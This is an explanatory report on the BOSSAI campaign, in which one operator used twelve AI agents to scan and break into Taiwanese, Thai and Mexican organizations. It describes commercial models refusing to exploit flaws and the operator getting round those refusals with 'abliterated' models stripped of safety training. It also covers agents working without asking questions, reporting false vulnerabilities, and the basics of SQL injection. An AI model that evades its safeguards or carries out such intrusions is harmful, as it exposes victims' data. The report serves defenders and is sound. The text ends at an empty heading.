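# Universities, financial firms and government systems targeted by the BOSSAI hacking campaign

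## The BOSSAI system and the server that revealed it

BOSSAI was a set of twelve AI agents that an attacker in Taiwan used in 2026 to look for weaknesses in other people's computer systems and, where that worked, to copy data from them. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal someone has given it, carrying out many steps by itself. It runs a program, reads the result and chooses what to try next. The name also refers to the whole hacking campaign, which listed hundreds of organizations in at least eleven countries and got data or access at about ten of those organizations.

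Most of what the public knows about the campaign comes from Acronis' *BOSSAI*, a report that the security company's Threat Research Unit published on 4 November 2026. It describes an operator with no clear affiliation who presumably wanted money. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that the researchers are highly confident the operator was one person based in Hualien City. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau, which also uses the name BOSSAI, has named three suspects, according to 張's *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體* (2026). A court has ordered two of them detained, according to 三立新聞網's *總是快一步！無照殯葬勾駭客集團* (2026). Both counts could be right if one of the three ran the agents alone, but that is a guess.

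### Twelve agents and a person in the middle

The agents had separate roles that sometimes overlapped. *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) lists managing infrastructure, scanning, writing reports and exploitation. Scanning means probing a system from outside to learn what software it runs or whether it has a flaw, and exploitation means using a flaw to get in. Nine of the twelve agents were active during the period the researchers examined.

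The agents could not communicate with one another directly. When one finished a report, such as a scanning agent's list of promising websites, the operator had to copy it into another agent's conversation before that agent could continue the work. Acronis calls the arrangement a "mesh" and writes of agents working together, which suggests a more automatic system than the operator had.

Within a task, however, the agents had a great deal of freedom. The operator had told them not to ask questions, and Acronis considers this autonomy excessive. Because the agents seldom stopped to ask, they produced a lot of text, which one person had to read, judge and pass on. Lagonsin reports that this was more than a single operator could manage efficiently.

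Little of the attacking software was new. The operator used open-source platforms for penetration testing, in which testers break into systems at the owners' request to find weaknesses. These platforms do not check whether the owner has given permission. Through servers built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting a language model to outside programs, the agents could also run long-established tools such as Nmap, which finds the machines and services that answer on a network. The computing power came from rented servers and some of the operator's own graphics processors. The researchers, quoted by Lagonsin, judged that AI gives one individual more reach without necessarily adding sophistication. The known break-ins support this view. *Lone attacker's AI agents pulled Taipei dispatch records* (Reyes, 2026) attributes the successes to default passwords, data left open to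 anyone and SQL injection, a very old kind of attack on databases.

### Refusals and mistakes

AI companies train their models to refuse to help with crime, and this training visibly affected the campaign. According to Acronis, commercial models helped the operator build infrastructure but resisted every prompt aimed at finding or exploiting a vulnerability. Several asked for proof that the work was legal and declined to continue when the operator supplied none. Chinese open models also refused, sometimes with lectures on the law.

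It is less certain how consistently the commercial models refused. The Hacker News reports that they "mostly" refused, while Lagonsin describes refusals "in several cases". Lagonsin's weaker wording is probably safer to rely on. Even if the models mostly refused, they still did coding and server work that the attacks depended on.

The operator fell back almost entirely on "abliterated" models for the attacks themselves. These models run on a person's own hardware and have had their safety training removed. They carried out the operator's requests, but Acronis describes them as less effective and short of computing resources, and notes that weaker models are prone to inventing things when they handle large amounts of data. Some agents reported vulnerabilities that did not exist, some mistook a failed test for a discovery, and others missed targets. Lagonsin reports that one of the penetration-testing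 tools was wrong in more than half of the findings it rated high or critical in severity. The Hacker News gives an example from Taiwan's national disaster-response center, where a scanning tool reported a nonexistent critical flaw in Apache, a widely used program for running websites.

Removing the refusals may itself have made the models worse. *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models*, published by the security company Tracebit in September 2026, tested this with 82 attacks on Tracebit's own practice network, using the model Qwen3.8-27B and abliterated versions of it. The abliterated versions reached administrator access in 2.3% of their runs and the original in 20.5%, which works out to one success in 43 runs and eight in 39. The sample is small and covers only one model, and Tracebit sells products for detecting AI attackers. The result fits what happened to BOSSAI's operator, but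 it doesn't show how much of the operator's trouble came from the missing safety training and how much from running weaker models on limited hardware.

### What was on the server

The researchers learned all this from the operator's own server. It was the platform from which the operator ran the attacks, though it first looked like a misconfigured development system. It held more than 90,000 files, among which The Hacker News lists the agents' conversations, the operator's command history, hacking tools, credentials and victims' data. Reyes, whose article is a self-described second-hand summary, reports that the researchers watched the operation for 12 days.

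Investigators usually have to reconstruct a break-in from the traces the intruder left in the victim's logs. Files from the attacker's side show things those logs cannot, including what the operator asked for and in what order, which organizations were still in the queue, and which requests a model refused. A copy of a university's user table on the attacker's disk also shows that the attacker has the table, even if the university doesn't know or admit it. The operator could have bought or downloaded the copy elsewhere, but that is unlikely if the command history records its extraction.

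The agents' own accounts of their successes deserve much less trust than a database's raw reply or a file of records that plainly belongs to the victim. The kind of language model that wrote these accounts was often wrong in this campaign about whether it had got into a system. The operator also pasted reports from one agent into another's conversation, so the second agent could start from a mistake in the report and repeat it. The same false finding would then appear in both logs and look as if it had been confirmed twice.

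Even a careful examination of the files will also leave gaps. The operator had other servers and rented machines, and work done there may have left no trace on this one. An organization that was only in the queue during the 12 days may have been attacked afterwards. The files can show that data arrived on the server, but not necessarily who has read or bought it since. The command history records what was typed but is weak evidence of how many people typed it, which the researchers and the Investigation Bureau disagree about.

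Another recent case rests on the same sort of evidence and is easily confused with this one because it also concerns Taiwan. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes an attack on the Taiwanese government in which the security company Dream recovered the attackers' workspace, an archive of roughly 1,400 files. Officials said that attack clearly came from overseas, whereas BOSSAI's operator worked from inside Taiwan. Taiwan's digital ministry investigated that attack itself and said the affected agencies had dealt with the intrusion, so there was a second source to compare with the attackers' files. For BOSSAI, the second source is the Investigation Bureau, but its account, as 張 reports it, concerns fire and ambulance systems.

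### The Taipei dispatch records

Taiwan's emergency services suffered the most serious confirmed harm. In Taipei, the agents pulled records from the dispatch system for 119, Taiwan's fire and ambulance number, through its API, the interface other programs use to request data. The records cover seven of the city's districts and give each incident's time, response type, case status and location down to the street. The Hacker News points out that these are case records and do not track ambulances live. The agents also found a Taipei fire department platform where anyone could see patient data from 2018, including heart readings and video from ambulances, without logging in. It is unclear whether the operator copied this data, because the researchers mention stolen medical data in their summary but describe only exposure in their detailed account of the platform.

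### SQL injection

The agents used SQL injection to get into the Taiwanese lending firm and the three Thai universities from which they took data. Most databases take instructions in a language called SQL, and the attack works on websites that fail to separate those instructions from the text that visitors type.

Suppose a library's website has a box for an author's name. A visitor types Chen, and the program behind the page puts together this command for the database:

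```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Chen'
```

The quotation marks show where the name begins and where it ends. The next visitor is looking for Flann O'Brien and types the surname:

```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'O'Brien'
```

Now the apostrophe closes the name after the letter O. The database treats the rest, "Brien" and a stray quotation mark, as part of the command and returns an error because the command is invalid. This visitor entered part of a command in the name box by accident, but an attacker can deliberately type text that forms a valid instruction, such as a request for the contents of another table in the same database. The website may then display user accounts where the book titles should be. The attacker needs no password because the website's program has already logged in to the database and passes the command along under its own account.

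Parameterized queries prevent this by keeping the command and the visitor's text apart. The programmer writes the command once, with a placeholder where the name will go:

```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?
```

The program sends the name separately from the command. The database treats the command as fixed and the name only as a value to look up, so nothing a visitor types can change what the command does. The apostrophe in O'Brien is treated as part of the name. If an attacker enters malicious text, the database searches for an author with that text as a name and finds no books.

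The remedy is old and takes little effort, but the flaw persists mostly because programmers have to apply it everywhere. A large organization may run hundreds of web pages that query a database, some of them written by people who left years ago, and a single page that still pastes text into commands can be enough for an attacker. The flaw is well suited to automated searching, and sqlmap, one of the tools connected to BOSSAI's agents, was built to find it.

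Security researchers call a place where the trick works an injection point. Taking data after finding one requires further steps and depends on what the website's account is allowed to read. Automated tests for injection points often rely on indirect signs, such as an error message or an unusually slow reply, which a badly maintained website can produce for other reasons. An agent's report of an injection point is therefore weak evidence that the flaw exists unless it is backed by rows from the victim's database, which are strong evidence.

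## What counts as a victim: scanned, attacked, entered, data taken

Published totals for the BOSSAI campaign range from about ten organizations to hundreds because they count different things. An organization could pass through up to five stages, and confirming each one requires separate evidence from the operator's server.

| Stage | Meaning | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The organization, or one of its systems, is on the operator's lists | The list itself |
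| Scanned | An agent probed the system from outside to learn what software it runs or whether it has a flaw | The command history or the scanning tool's output |
| Attacked | An agent tried to break in, successfully or not | A log of the attempt, such as a series of guessed passwords |
| Entered | The agents reached data or functions closed to the public | The system's own reply, with something in it that an outsider could not see |
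| Data taken | The operator has copies of the victim's data | The copies |

The hardest distinction to make is between scanning and attacking. The agents were clearly scanning when they examined fire-department systems in five cities to identify the software, and clearly attacking when they guessed logins at the national fire agency's portal. But a tool such as sqlmap tests for SQL injection by trying it on the website, which one researcher might call a scan and another an attack. The number of organizations counted as attacked depends partly on how such tests are classified.

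Agents' claims were often wrong in this campaign, so an agent's claim alone doesn't show that it entered a system. A list of the tables in a private database, or a page that only administrators can open, would be much better evidence.

Some methods of entry come closer to data theft than others. An agent that succeeds with SQL injection may already have some of the victim's data in its logs, while one that logs in with a password may have seen only a menu.

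Phrases such as "no confirmed access" describe only the evidence the researchers had, so an organization in that group may still have lost data. For example, The Hacker News reports no confirmed access at the national fire agency's login portal, but *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊* (詹, 2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors accuse the suspects of breaking into systems belonging to the agency and to Taoyuan's fire department. The two accounts are compatible, because the suspects could have entered a different system at the agency or worked from a server the researchers never saw. The alleged scheme also began in April, and the researchers watched for only 12 days.

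The prosecutors' accusation remains unproven, and the undertakers' quick arrival after deaths is weaker evidence for it than it seems. They must have had inside information, but it may not have come from a hacked computer. 詹 reports that the man accused of organizing the scheme also bought radios programmed with the fire service's channels and used them to listen to ambulance communications.

### Eleven countries and three countries

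Acronis counts hundreds of targeted organizations in eleven countries, while The Hacker News writes "at least 11". The agents collected data or accessed systems at about ten of these organizations, all in Taiwan, Thailand and Mexico. According to Reyes, they attacked about 15 more without a confirmed break-in. In at least eight other countries, targets had only been scanned or queued when the researchers looked.

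The counts of eleven and three countries are both correct. BOSSAI had targets in eleven countries, and its agents got data or access in three of them.

The figures of 15 organizations and eight countries appear only in Reyes' second-hand summary. The count of eight countries is consistent with the other totals, since three and eight make eleven, but the count of 15 organizations can't be checked this way.

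If Reyes is right, the agents attacked roughly 25 organizations, all in Taiwan, Thailand or Mexico. Even if "hundreds" of target organizations means only 200, the agents attacked about one in eight and got data or access at ten, or one in twenty. Ten out of 25 is not a reliable measure of the agents' success rate, because some of the 15 unconfirmed attacks may have worked and the agents presumably concentrated on systems that already looked weak.

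Long target lists are common in this kind of case, but they are poor evidence of damage. Talos, Cisco's security research group, found a list of about 170,000 web addresses on the server of an attacker it calls UAT-10147, but it identifies affected servers in only five countries. Totals also depend on whether they count targets or organizations. In Thailand, BOSSAI's operator had 489 potential targets at 45 institutions, an average of about eleven per institution.

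The total of about ten may also include targets that were not broken into, because "collected data or accessed systems" covers more than break-ins. The Mexican data consists of phone records that the operator compiled from official sources, possibly without breaking into anything. Acronis' summary lists confirmed breaches only at universities and emergency services providers. Counting only those breaches, the known cases are in two countries, Taiwan and Thailand, rather than three.

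Acronis also omits the Taiwanese lender from its sentence about confirmed breaches, although The Hacker News reports that the agents pulled data from one of the lender's account tables. The researchers may have been less sure about the lender, or may have mentioned only the cases they considered most serious. The second explanation seems more likely, because The Hacker News describes the theft without the reservations it attaches to other targets.

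Published descriptions account for seven of the ten, all outside Mexico: the Taipei dispatch system, the patient platform, the dispatch vendor, the lender and three universities. The remaining three or so could be the Mexican agencies whose data the operator used, or victims that neither The Hacker News nor Reyes mentions.

### Patient data that needed no login

The Taipei fire department platform with patient data from 2018 is difficult to place on the scale. It required no login, so the agents had no barrier to get past and, by the definition above, did not enter it. But the data was exposed, whether or not anyone copied it.

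Attackers can take exposed data without breaking in, and the case then moves directly to "data taken". Acronis' summary suggests that this happened somewhere in the campaign, since it mentions "confirmed data exfiltration of medical data and PII". Exfiltration means copying data out of a system, and PII is personally identifiable information, such as names and addresses. However, the detailed account of the platform mentions only exposure.

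The operator may have copied the patient data, and the detailed account may omit this. Alternatively, "medical data" in the summary could refer to the Taipei dispatch records, which the operator certainly obtained and which include the type of response to each emergency. Or the summary may describe data as stolen when it was only exposed.

The operator may also have copies of some patients' data without having downloaded the whole collection. The agents probably opened a few records to learn that the platform held heart readings and ambulance video, and their logs may still contain some of that material. The word "exfiltration" could cover both a few samples and the whole collection, although the difference is large for the patients.

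There is good evidence that the records were exposed. Theft is plausible, but the published accounts don't establish it, and none describes a bulk download. The fire department might be able to determine whether data was taken if it still has the platform's access logs, because web servers commonly record how much data they send to each visitor. Those logs could also show whether anyone else had found the records before BOSSAI did.

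### The dispatch vendor's database

At a company that supplies fire-dispatch technology, the agents logged in to a database's administration panel with the software's default username and password for root, normally the account with the fullest permissions. This gave them access to at least 18 tables. They also tried and failed to use a publicly known flaw to install a web shell, a program that would have let the operator run commands on the server.

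The agents clearly entered this system, since the panel was meant for administrators. But neither The Hacker News nor Reyes mentions them copying data, and The Hacker News reports only that they gained access to the tables.

The operator could easily have taken the data without the web shell, because administration panels usually have an export function and a root account can normally read every table. However, such a panel also tends to list the table names at login, so the researchers could have got the figure of 18 from that list even if no agent had opened a table. Without exported files or query results from the operator's server, the vendor counts as "entered" rather than "data taken".

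The number of tables is also a poor guide to the possible harm, because one table might contain a few settings and another every emergency call a fire department had handled. A dispatch vendor may well store its customers' data, and a theft of that data would affect fire departments whose own systems the agents never touched. The published accounts do not describe what the tables contained.

### Missing names, numbers and dates

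The published accounts do not name the lender, the three universities or the dispatch vendor. This is defensible, because naming them could lead other attackers to a system that is still vulnerable or embarrass an organization that has not yet informed the people affected. But without the names, journalists cannot ask the victims for confirmation, and a student at a Thai university cannot find out whether the operator has their details.

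Counts of records are almost as scarce. The only substantial figure is about 206,800 Mexican phone records. There is no public estimate of how many people the data from the confirmed break-ins describes. Other investigators have been more specific. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1646* gives 85 compromised credentials and more than 2,564 stolen personnel records for an attack on Taiwanese government systems in July 2026.

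The individual break-ins have no published dates. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau says the attacks on fire and ambulance systems began in April 2026, and Acronis wrote on 4 November that it had identified the campaign "in recent weeks". The intrusions at the universities and the lender could have happened at almost any point between those dates, or earlier. Without dates, it is harder for an organization that suspects it was a victim to search its logs, which it may delete after a few months.

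### Whether anyone told the victims

According to The Hacker News, Acronis does not say whether it informed the affected organizations or Taiwan's authorities, or whether the exposed data is still accessible. Reyes recommends treating both questions as open. Acronis may have told the victims privately, as security companies often do, but no public evidence shows that it did.

Some companies state whom they notified before publishing their findings. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), a report on a different campaign by the security company Hunt.io, opens with a note that the company had informed the affected countries' national computer emergency response teams and delayed publication until 3 September 2026. These teams handle security incidents and can warn the organizations concerned. Such a note can reassure readers without identifying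 any victims.

The fire department in Taoyuan, Taiwan, says it changed the security of its system's connections to other systems after receiving an intelligence warning, as both 張 and 詹 report. It does not say who sent the warning or when. The department also plans to change its encryption settings regularly and test its systems for weaknesses.

The warning may not have come from Acronis, because Taiwanese investigators could have alerted the fire department at any point during their own inquiry. According to 詹, that inquiry began with a quarrel in September between an undertaker and a bereaved family. Police responding to the quarrel searched the undertaker, found a drug cartridge and made an arrest, and prosecutors then traced the case to the suspected hackers.

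The Taoyuan statement is therefore poor evidence that anyone contacted the other victims. The Taiwanese investigators were following stolen ambulance data, so they would have had no obvious reason to contact a lender or a university in Thailand unless they found those organizations' data on the computers they seized in November. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) also notes that neither Acronis' findings nor the police statement ties the three suspects to every episode in the wider campaign.

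## The Thai universities

BOSSAI's only known victims in Thailand are universities. The Thai news outlet SpringNews published the most detailed public account of them on 12 November 2026, eight days after Acronis' report, crediting a Facebook post by Thailand's National Cyber Security Agency (NCSA). Unlike The Hacker News and Reyes, the SpringNews article describes the kinds of data the agents took and mentions two more universities with the same flaw.

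The NCSA was probably passing on Acronis' results rather than its own, since SpringNews attributes the findings to the researchers' analysis. The Thai and English accounts agree on most of the numbers, but this isn't independent confirmation if both accounts came from Acronis. The exact wording of the SpringNews article may also be unreliable. It contains bracketed reference numbers but no reference list, so the writer may have copied parts of it from another document or an AI assistant's answer.

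### From 489 systems to three universities

According to The Hacker News, the agents selected 489 potential targets across 45 institutions, then used SQL injection to collect data from three universities. SpringNews describes the targets as connection points or subsystems. They can't all be separate universities, because Thailand has only about 150 universities and colleges. A single university may run an admissions site, a library catalogue, a course registration system and dozens of pages that individual faculties set up and no longer maintain.

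The large universities probably had many of these targets each, and some small colleges only one or two. Several targets may also share a database, so a flaw in one could expose the others' data.

Data theft is confirmed at three of the 45 institutions, or about 7%. Including the two universities where theft is unconfirmed brings the figure to five, or about 11%. The share of the 489 systems that had data stolen is unknown because nobody has published the number. If it was one system at each of the three universities, the share would be 0.6%.

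The sources differ on what happened to the other institutions. The Hacker News writes that the agents "selected" the targets, and Reyes, who relies on that article, repeats the word. SpringNews reports that the agents scanned systems at all 45 universities. An attacker can compile a long list of a university's systems without sending anything to them, for instance by using search engines or the public logs of website encryption certificates. So an institution could be on the target list without an agent having probed it.

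The difference affects how to read the 7%. If the agents tested all 45 institutions, they succeeded at about one in 15. If they had tested only 20 by the time the researchers looked, three successes would be 15%, and more might have followed. The agents could plausibly have scanned all 45, because scanning takes the least effort and is the easiest step to automate, but only SpringNews reports it, and its writer may have used "scanned" loosely.

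The percentages are also weak evidence about Thai universities in general, because the operator didn't choose the 45 at random and the agents are known to have missed targets. Some of the other 40 institutions may well have the same flaw.

### Two more universities with the same flaw

SpringNews reports that two more universities had the same type of vulnerability, and that checks for data theft were still under way. It does not identify who was checking. The NCSA or the universities may have been doing so, or SpringNews may have loosely translated a remark by Acronis that theft was unconfirmed. No result has become public since.

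A university can have such a flaw without losing data through it. *國立暨南國際大學圖書館資料庫注入攻擊 (SQL Injection)* (chanaxss, 2025), a report to the Taiwanese vulnerability disclosure website HITCON ZeroDay, describes an SQL injection flaw in the library system of National Chi Nan University in Taiwan. The entry rates the risk as high because an attacker could have obtained the complete database, including many users' personal details, and altered or destroyed it. It does not allege that anyone did. The university asked for a retest 19 days after the website received the report, and the website published the entry in September 2025.

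The two Thai universities may, like National Chi Nan University, have had a serious flaw but lost no data. They may also have lost as much data as the other three, with the copies stored on another of the operator's machines. The agents and their tools produced many false findings, so it is also possible that one or both universities never had the flaw. The evidence for the flaw is stronger if the researchers saw a reply from the database than if they saw only an agent's report, and the published accounts do not make clear which they saw.

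On the scale used for the other victims, the three universities count as "data taken". The two others count as "attacked", or as "entered" if the agents received any non-public data from their databases.

### What the agents took

SpringNews reported that the stolen data concerned administrators and students. A summary by Acronis supports this in general terms, listing universities among the confirmed breaches and personal information among the stolen data. Little else about the data's contents is public.

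No published account lists the details stored about each person. Student records often contain a name, student number, faculty, email address and telephone number, and in Thailand they may include the 13-digit national identity number, but none of these has been confirmed here. It is also unclear whether all three universities lost both administrator and student data, or whether some lost only one kind.

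There is no figure for the number of people affected either. An attacker who finds an injection point may copy a few rows to prove that it works or take the whole table, so the total for the three universities could be anything from a handful of people to well over 100,000. Former students may be among them. iThome's *【資安日報】6月12日，Oracle PeopleSoft零時差漏洞被用於大規模攻擊* (2026) reports that the theft of student records from the University of Nottingham in Britain in June 2026 may have affected 450,000 students. That is several times the number who study there at any one time, presumably because the system also keeps graduates' records.

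The most important uncertainty is whether the agents took administrators' passwords. SpringNews mentions these passwords only in a general warning about what criminals can do with leaked data, not in its list of what the agents took. "Administrators' data" could mean names and email addresses. But websites commonly store an administrator's username and password in the same table, so an attacker who copied the table would probably have both.

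Even then the passwords might not be readable. A well-built website stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled value that nobody can directly convert back. The attacker has to guess passwords, compute the hash of each guess and look for a match. This is slow with hashing methods designed for passwords and very fast with older ones such as MD5. A website that still has an SQL injection flaw may be old enough to use MD5, or to store passwords with no protection, but this is a guess about the three universities.

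### Stolen passwords and stolen student records

If the operator did get working administrator passwords, the main danger is further access. An administrator can usually change pages, create accounts and upload files, and might be able to open records that the SQL injection did not reach. The operator could still log in after the university fixed the flaw in its website, unless it also changed the passwords. Some administrators use one password for several systems, which could let an attacker into email or the university's internal network.

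Student records are useful for deceiving people, though they don't normally give access to any system by themselves. SpringNews warns of impersonation and of "call-center" fraud, the usual Thai name for organized telephone scams, in which callers often pose as police or bank staff. A caller who knows a student's name, faculty and student number can sound convincing when asking for an overdue fee. The University of Nottingham similarly warned its students to watch for unfamiliar emails, messages and calls.

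Stolen student records may also stay useful to criminals for years, because a date of birth can't be changed and a national identity number is very hard to change. A university can cancel an administrator's password within minutes of learning about the theft. A few administrators' passwords could still be the more urgent problem for the university, while the student records could do more lasting harm to more people.

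Student records can sometimes give access to accounts as well. Some organizations set a new user's first password to a date of birth or an identity number, and help desk staff may accept such details as proof of identity.

### ThaiCERT's advice

The Thai authorities have responded publicly with the NCSA's post and six recommendations from ThaiCERT, the national computer security incident team, which works under the NCSA. The recommendations are general good practice for all organizations rather than instructions for this attack. The six measures, as listed by SpringNews, would likely affect an SQL injection attack as follows.

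| ThaiCERT's recommendation | Likely effect on this attack |
|---|---|
| Check websites and APIs regularly for vulnerabilities | Could have found the flaw before the agents did |
| Update systems and close vulnerabilities as soon as they come to light | Would have stopped the attack, provided that someone corrected the faulty code |
| Require multi-factor authentication | None on the theft, but makes stolen passwords less useful |
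| Limit access to data according to each person's role | Could have reduced the loss, if the limits also covered the website's own database account |
| Watch logs for scanning and unusual extraction of data | Could have revealed the attack in time to interrupt it |
| Rehearse the response to an incident | None on the theft, but speeds up everything afterwards |

Only the first two recommendations together would have prevented the theft. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, protects a login page, but SQL injection bypasses it.

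The recommendation to "update systems" only helps with flaws that the software's maker has already corrected. Many SQL injection flaws are in code that an organization's own staff or a contractor wrote, so no update will fix them. Someone has to find the vulnerable page and rewrite its query. The six recommendations do not mention parameterized queries, the standard remedy, although a programmer looking for vulnerabilities would soon come across that technique.

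Software updates matter more against another threat that ThaiCERT warned about later in November. PostToday's *ThaiCERT เตือนแฮกเกอร์ระดมใช้ AI เจาะระบบ ไทยเสี่ยงตกเป็นเป้า* (2026) describes a group called GT13 that uses AI agents to break into organizations around the world. ThaiCERT considered Thai users of major software at risk and urged them to install security patches quickly. A university that followed this advice fully might be well protected against GT13 but still have the flaw that BOSSAI's agents used.

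Watching the logs would have helped more against some forms of SQL injection than others. Sometimes the website never displays the stolen data, and the attacker has to work it out from yes-or-no questions, such as whether the first letter of a name comes before M. Each character takes about seven questions, so copying 1,000 records of 50 characters each would take around 350,000 requests, which should stand out in the log of a faculty website. If the website displays the data directly, a few requests may be enough, and an administrator could easily overlook them. It isn't clear from the published accounts which form the agents used at the three universities.

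Logs are also the best way for a university to find out now whether it was a victim. It can search them for the indicators of compromise listed in Acronis' report, which are technical traces such as the internet addresses of an attacker's machines. ThaiCERT is well placed to help. PostToday's *สกมช. ผนึกข่าวกรองไซเบอร์ GSP ยกระดับเกราะป้องกันไทยเชิงรุก* (2026) describes ThaiCERT's main task as screening threats for their relevance to Thailand, and reports that the NCSA combines outside threat data through MISP, a platform for sharing such indicators. Whether ThaiCERT sent BOSSAI's indicators to the 45 institutions is not public.

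### What Thai law requires after a breach

Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act, in full force since June 2022, makes a university responsible for the security of the personal data it holds. Under Section 37, the university must report a breach to the national regulator, the Office of the Personal Data Protection Committee, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must do so without delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If the risk is high, the university must also tell the people affected and explain what it is doing to help them. An organization that fails to meet these duties can face an administrative fine of up to 3 million baht, or roughly $90,000.

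Unauthorized access can count as a breach under the regulator's rules even if the intruder copies nothing. The three universities with confirmed thefts would almost certainly have to notify the regulator. They would also have to tell their students if the breach posed a high risk, which depends on details missing from the public accounts. Stolen identity numbers or readable passwords would very probably meet that test, but a list of names and faculties might not. For the two other universities, the duty to notify depends on whether the agents got into the database, because an unused flaw isn't a breach.

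The 72 hours begin only when the university becomes aware of the breach. Under rules that the regulator issued in 2022, an organization that hears of a possible breach must promptly check whether the information is credible, so a call from Acronis or ThaiCERT would have obliged a university to check. The same rules allow a late notification, with good reasons, up to 15 days after the organization becomes aware. There is no public evidence that anyone contacted the three universities. If the NCSA had done so by 12 November, when the SpringNews article appeared, and the universities had confirmed the thefts at once, even the extended period would have ended by 27 November.

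Researchers sometimes warn universities directly. The attack on Nottingham was part of a wider campaign by the extortion group ShinyHunters. iThome reports that the security company Mandiant and Google's threat intelligence group alerted more than 100 organizations that might be targets, 68% of them in higher education.

None of the three Thai universities has identified itself, and no notification from them about BOSSAI is public. This is weak evidence that they failed to report, because notifications go to the regulator and the Act does not require anyone to publish them. A warning to thousands of students would be harder to keep private, so the lack of any sign of one suggests that the universities did not warn students widely, perhaps because they judged the risk to be low or don't know about the theft.

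The Thai government has been more open about an attack on its own systems, which has no known connection to BOSSAI. Thailand Business News' *Thailand Confirms Cyberattack Targeting Prime Minister’s Office and Consular Data* (2026) reports that officials confirmed the attack and named the bodies concerned. Nottingham confirmed its breach after ShinyHunters had publicly claimed the theft, which left the university little reason to keep quiet. BOSSAI's operator is not known to have made such a claim, so the Thai universities have not been under the same pressure to confirm a breach.

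## The Taiwanese lender and other financial targets

BOSSAI's agents also used SQL injection to take data from a lending firm in Taiwan, the only financial company publicly reported to have lost data in the campaign. Acronis lists banks and lenders among the targets, and press coverage often mentions "financial firms" in the plural, which can suggest that several lost data.

### Sixteen injection points

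Lagonsin gives the most technical detail about the theft. The agents attacked the firm's Microsoft SQL Server database through the firm's website and extracted account information. Lagonsin reports 16 confirmed injection points.

The figure of 16 refers to weak points in one firm's website, not to databases or victims. A login form, a loan calculator and a branch search could each contain several. There may be fewer than 16 separate flaws, because a tool such as sqlmap often finds several techniques that work on the same input, and it isn't clear how the researchers counted.

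One of the 16 injection points would have been enough for the theft, but fixing only the page the agents used would leave the other 15 open. The number of flaws also suggests that the website's programmers routinely pasted visitors' text into database commands, so pages the agents never tested may have the same problem.

The evidence for this theft is fairly strong. An agent or its tool could have been wrong about some of the 16 points, but the extracted data shows that at least one worked. The three English-language accounts agree on the theft, but this adds little because they all derive from Acronis.

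The agents may have been able to do more than read data. SQL Server often lets an attacker add a second command to the first, which can be enough to change or delete records. Its xp_cmdshell function runs commands on the server itself. The function is off by default, but an attacker can turn it on if the website logs in to the database with full administrator rights. Neither Lagonsin nor Reyes reports that the agents tried this at the lender.

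### What "account" might mean

The Hacker News reports that the agents pulled data from "an account table", and Lagonsin refers to "account information". Neither Lagonsin nor Reyes explains what "account" means here or says how many rows the table had. Lagonsin mentions a table of 2,563 rows, but it belonged to one of the Thai universities and listed administrators.

The agents could have copied anything from a few test accounts to the details of everyone who had ever applied to the lender for a loan. Reyes describes the lender's table as "taken", which suggests the whole table, but Reyes's article summarizes The Hacker News, whose wording would also fit a sample of ten rows.

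Website developers commonly use the name "account" for the table of people who can log in, so the table most likely held logins, though this is a guess. The logins could have belonged to staff or customers. A lender might also use the name for its loan accounts, with each borrower's balance and repayments, or for the bank accounts it pays loans into.

Staff logins could be the most dangerous of these, even if there were only a few. An employee who processes applications can normally open all of them, so one working password might expose far more people than the stolen table listed. As at the universities, the risk depends on whether the firm stored its passwords in readable form and whether it has since changed them.

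Each customer password would put fewer people at risk, but customers may have used the same one for their email or bank. If the table held loan records, the main danger would be fraud. Loan applications usually contain an identity number, an employer, an income and a bank account number, which could help a criminal borrow in someone else's name. Applicants are also good targets for a common scam in which a caller poses as the lender, claims a mistake has frozen the loan and asks for a deposit to release it.

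Customer tables at financial companies sometimes hold much less than this. *與防詐軟體Whoscall同集團 袋鼠金融遭駭* (謝, 2026) describes a recent break-in at 袋鼠金融 ("Kangaroo Finance"), a Taiwanese financial services website in the same group as the anti-scam app Whoscall. The company's investigation found that the intruders had probably reached the names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses of some customers who had applied for credit cards or loans and then claimed gifts through the membership system. The company knew of no resulting fraud or financial loss. If the BOSSAI lender's table was similar, the main risk to its customers would be scam calls and emails.

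There is no public evidence that BOSSAI was responsible for the intrusion at 袋鼠金融 or that 袋鼠金融 is the unnamed lender. The two cases are easy to confuse because both involved automated AI attacks.

### Lenders and banks

The Taiwanese lender that BOSSAI targeted could also be confused with Bank SinoPac, because English-language financial news often uses "lender" to mean "bank". On 4 November 2026, the day Acronis published its findings, Bank SinoPac announced that hackers had made NT$41.76 million (about US$1.3 million) in unauthorized transfers from hundreds of customers' accounts. EconoTimes' *Bank SinoPac Says Supplier Settings Enabled NT$41.76 Million in Unauthorized Transfers* (2026) calls the bank "a Taiwanese lender". The attackers exploited a supplier's security settings, and the bank said it had found no sign of leaked personal data. The lender in the BOSSAI campaign lost data, and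 no report of that attack mentions stolen money, so the two are almost certainly different companies.

The Taiwanese lender targeted in the BOSSAI campaign is probably not a bank. Acronis lists "banks and lenders", which suggests they are different kinds of target, and Lagonsin calls the victim a "lending services firm". It could be a finance company that lends its own money or a broker that passes applications to banks. A broker can hold as much information about an applicant as the company that makes the loan.

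In Taiwan, whether a lender is a bank affects who supervises it. Banks take deposits from the public, which other companies may not do without special permission. Banks need a license from the Financial Supervisory Commission (FSC), which inspects them, sets rules for their computer security and can punish them for breaking those rules.

Companies that only lend have much lighter supervision. As of 2025, Taiwan had no dedicated law for finance companies, despite years of debate. They registered with the Ministry of Economic Affairs like any other business, and the ministry did not examine their lending or computer systems as the FSC does for banks. Pawnshops come under the Ministry of the Interior and local governments. The FSC has some influence over finance companies that belong to banking groups.

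If the victim was an independent finance company or a broker, it may never have had to show a financial regulator that its website was secure. That could help explain why it still had so many old-fashioned flaws, although licensed banks have had SQL injection flaws too.

### The other banks and lenders

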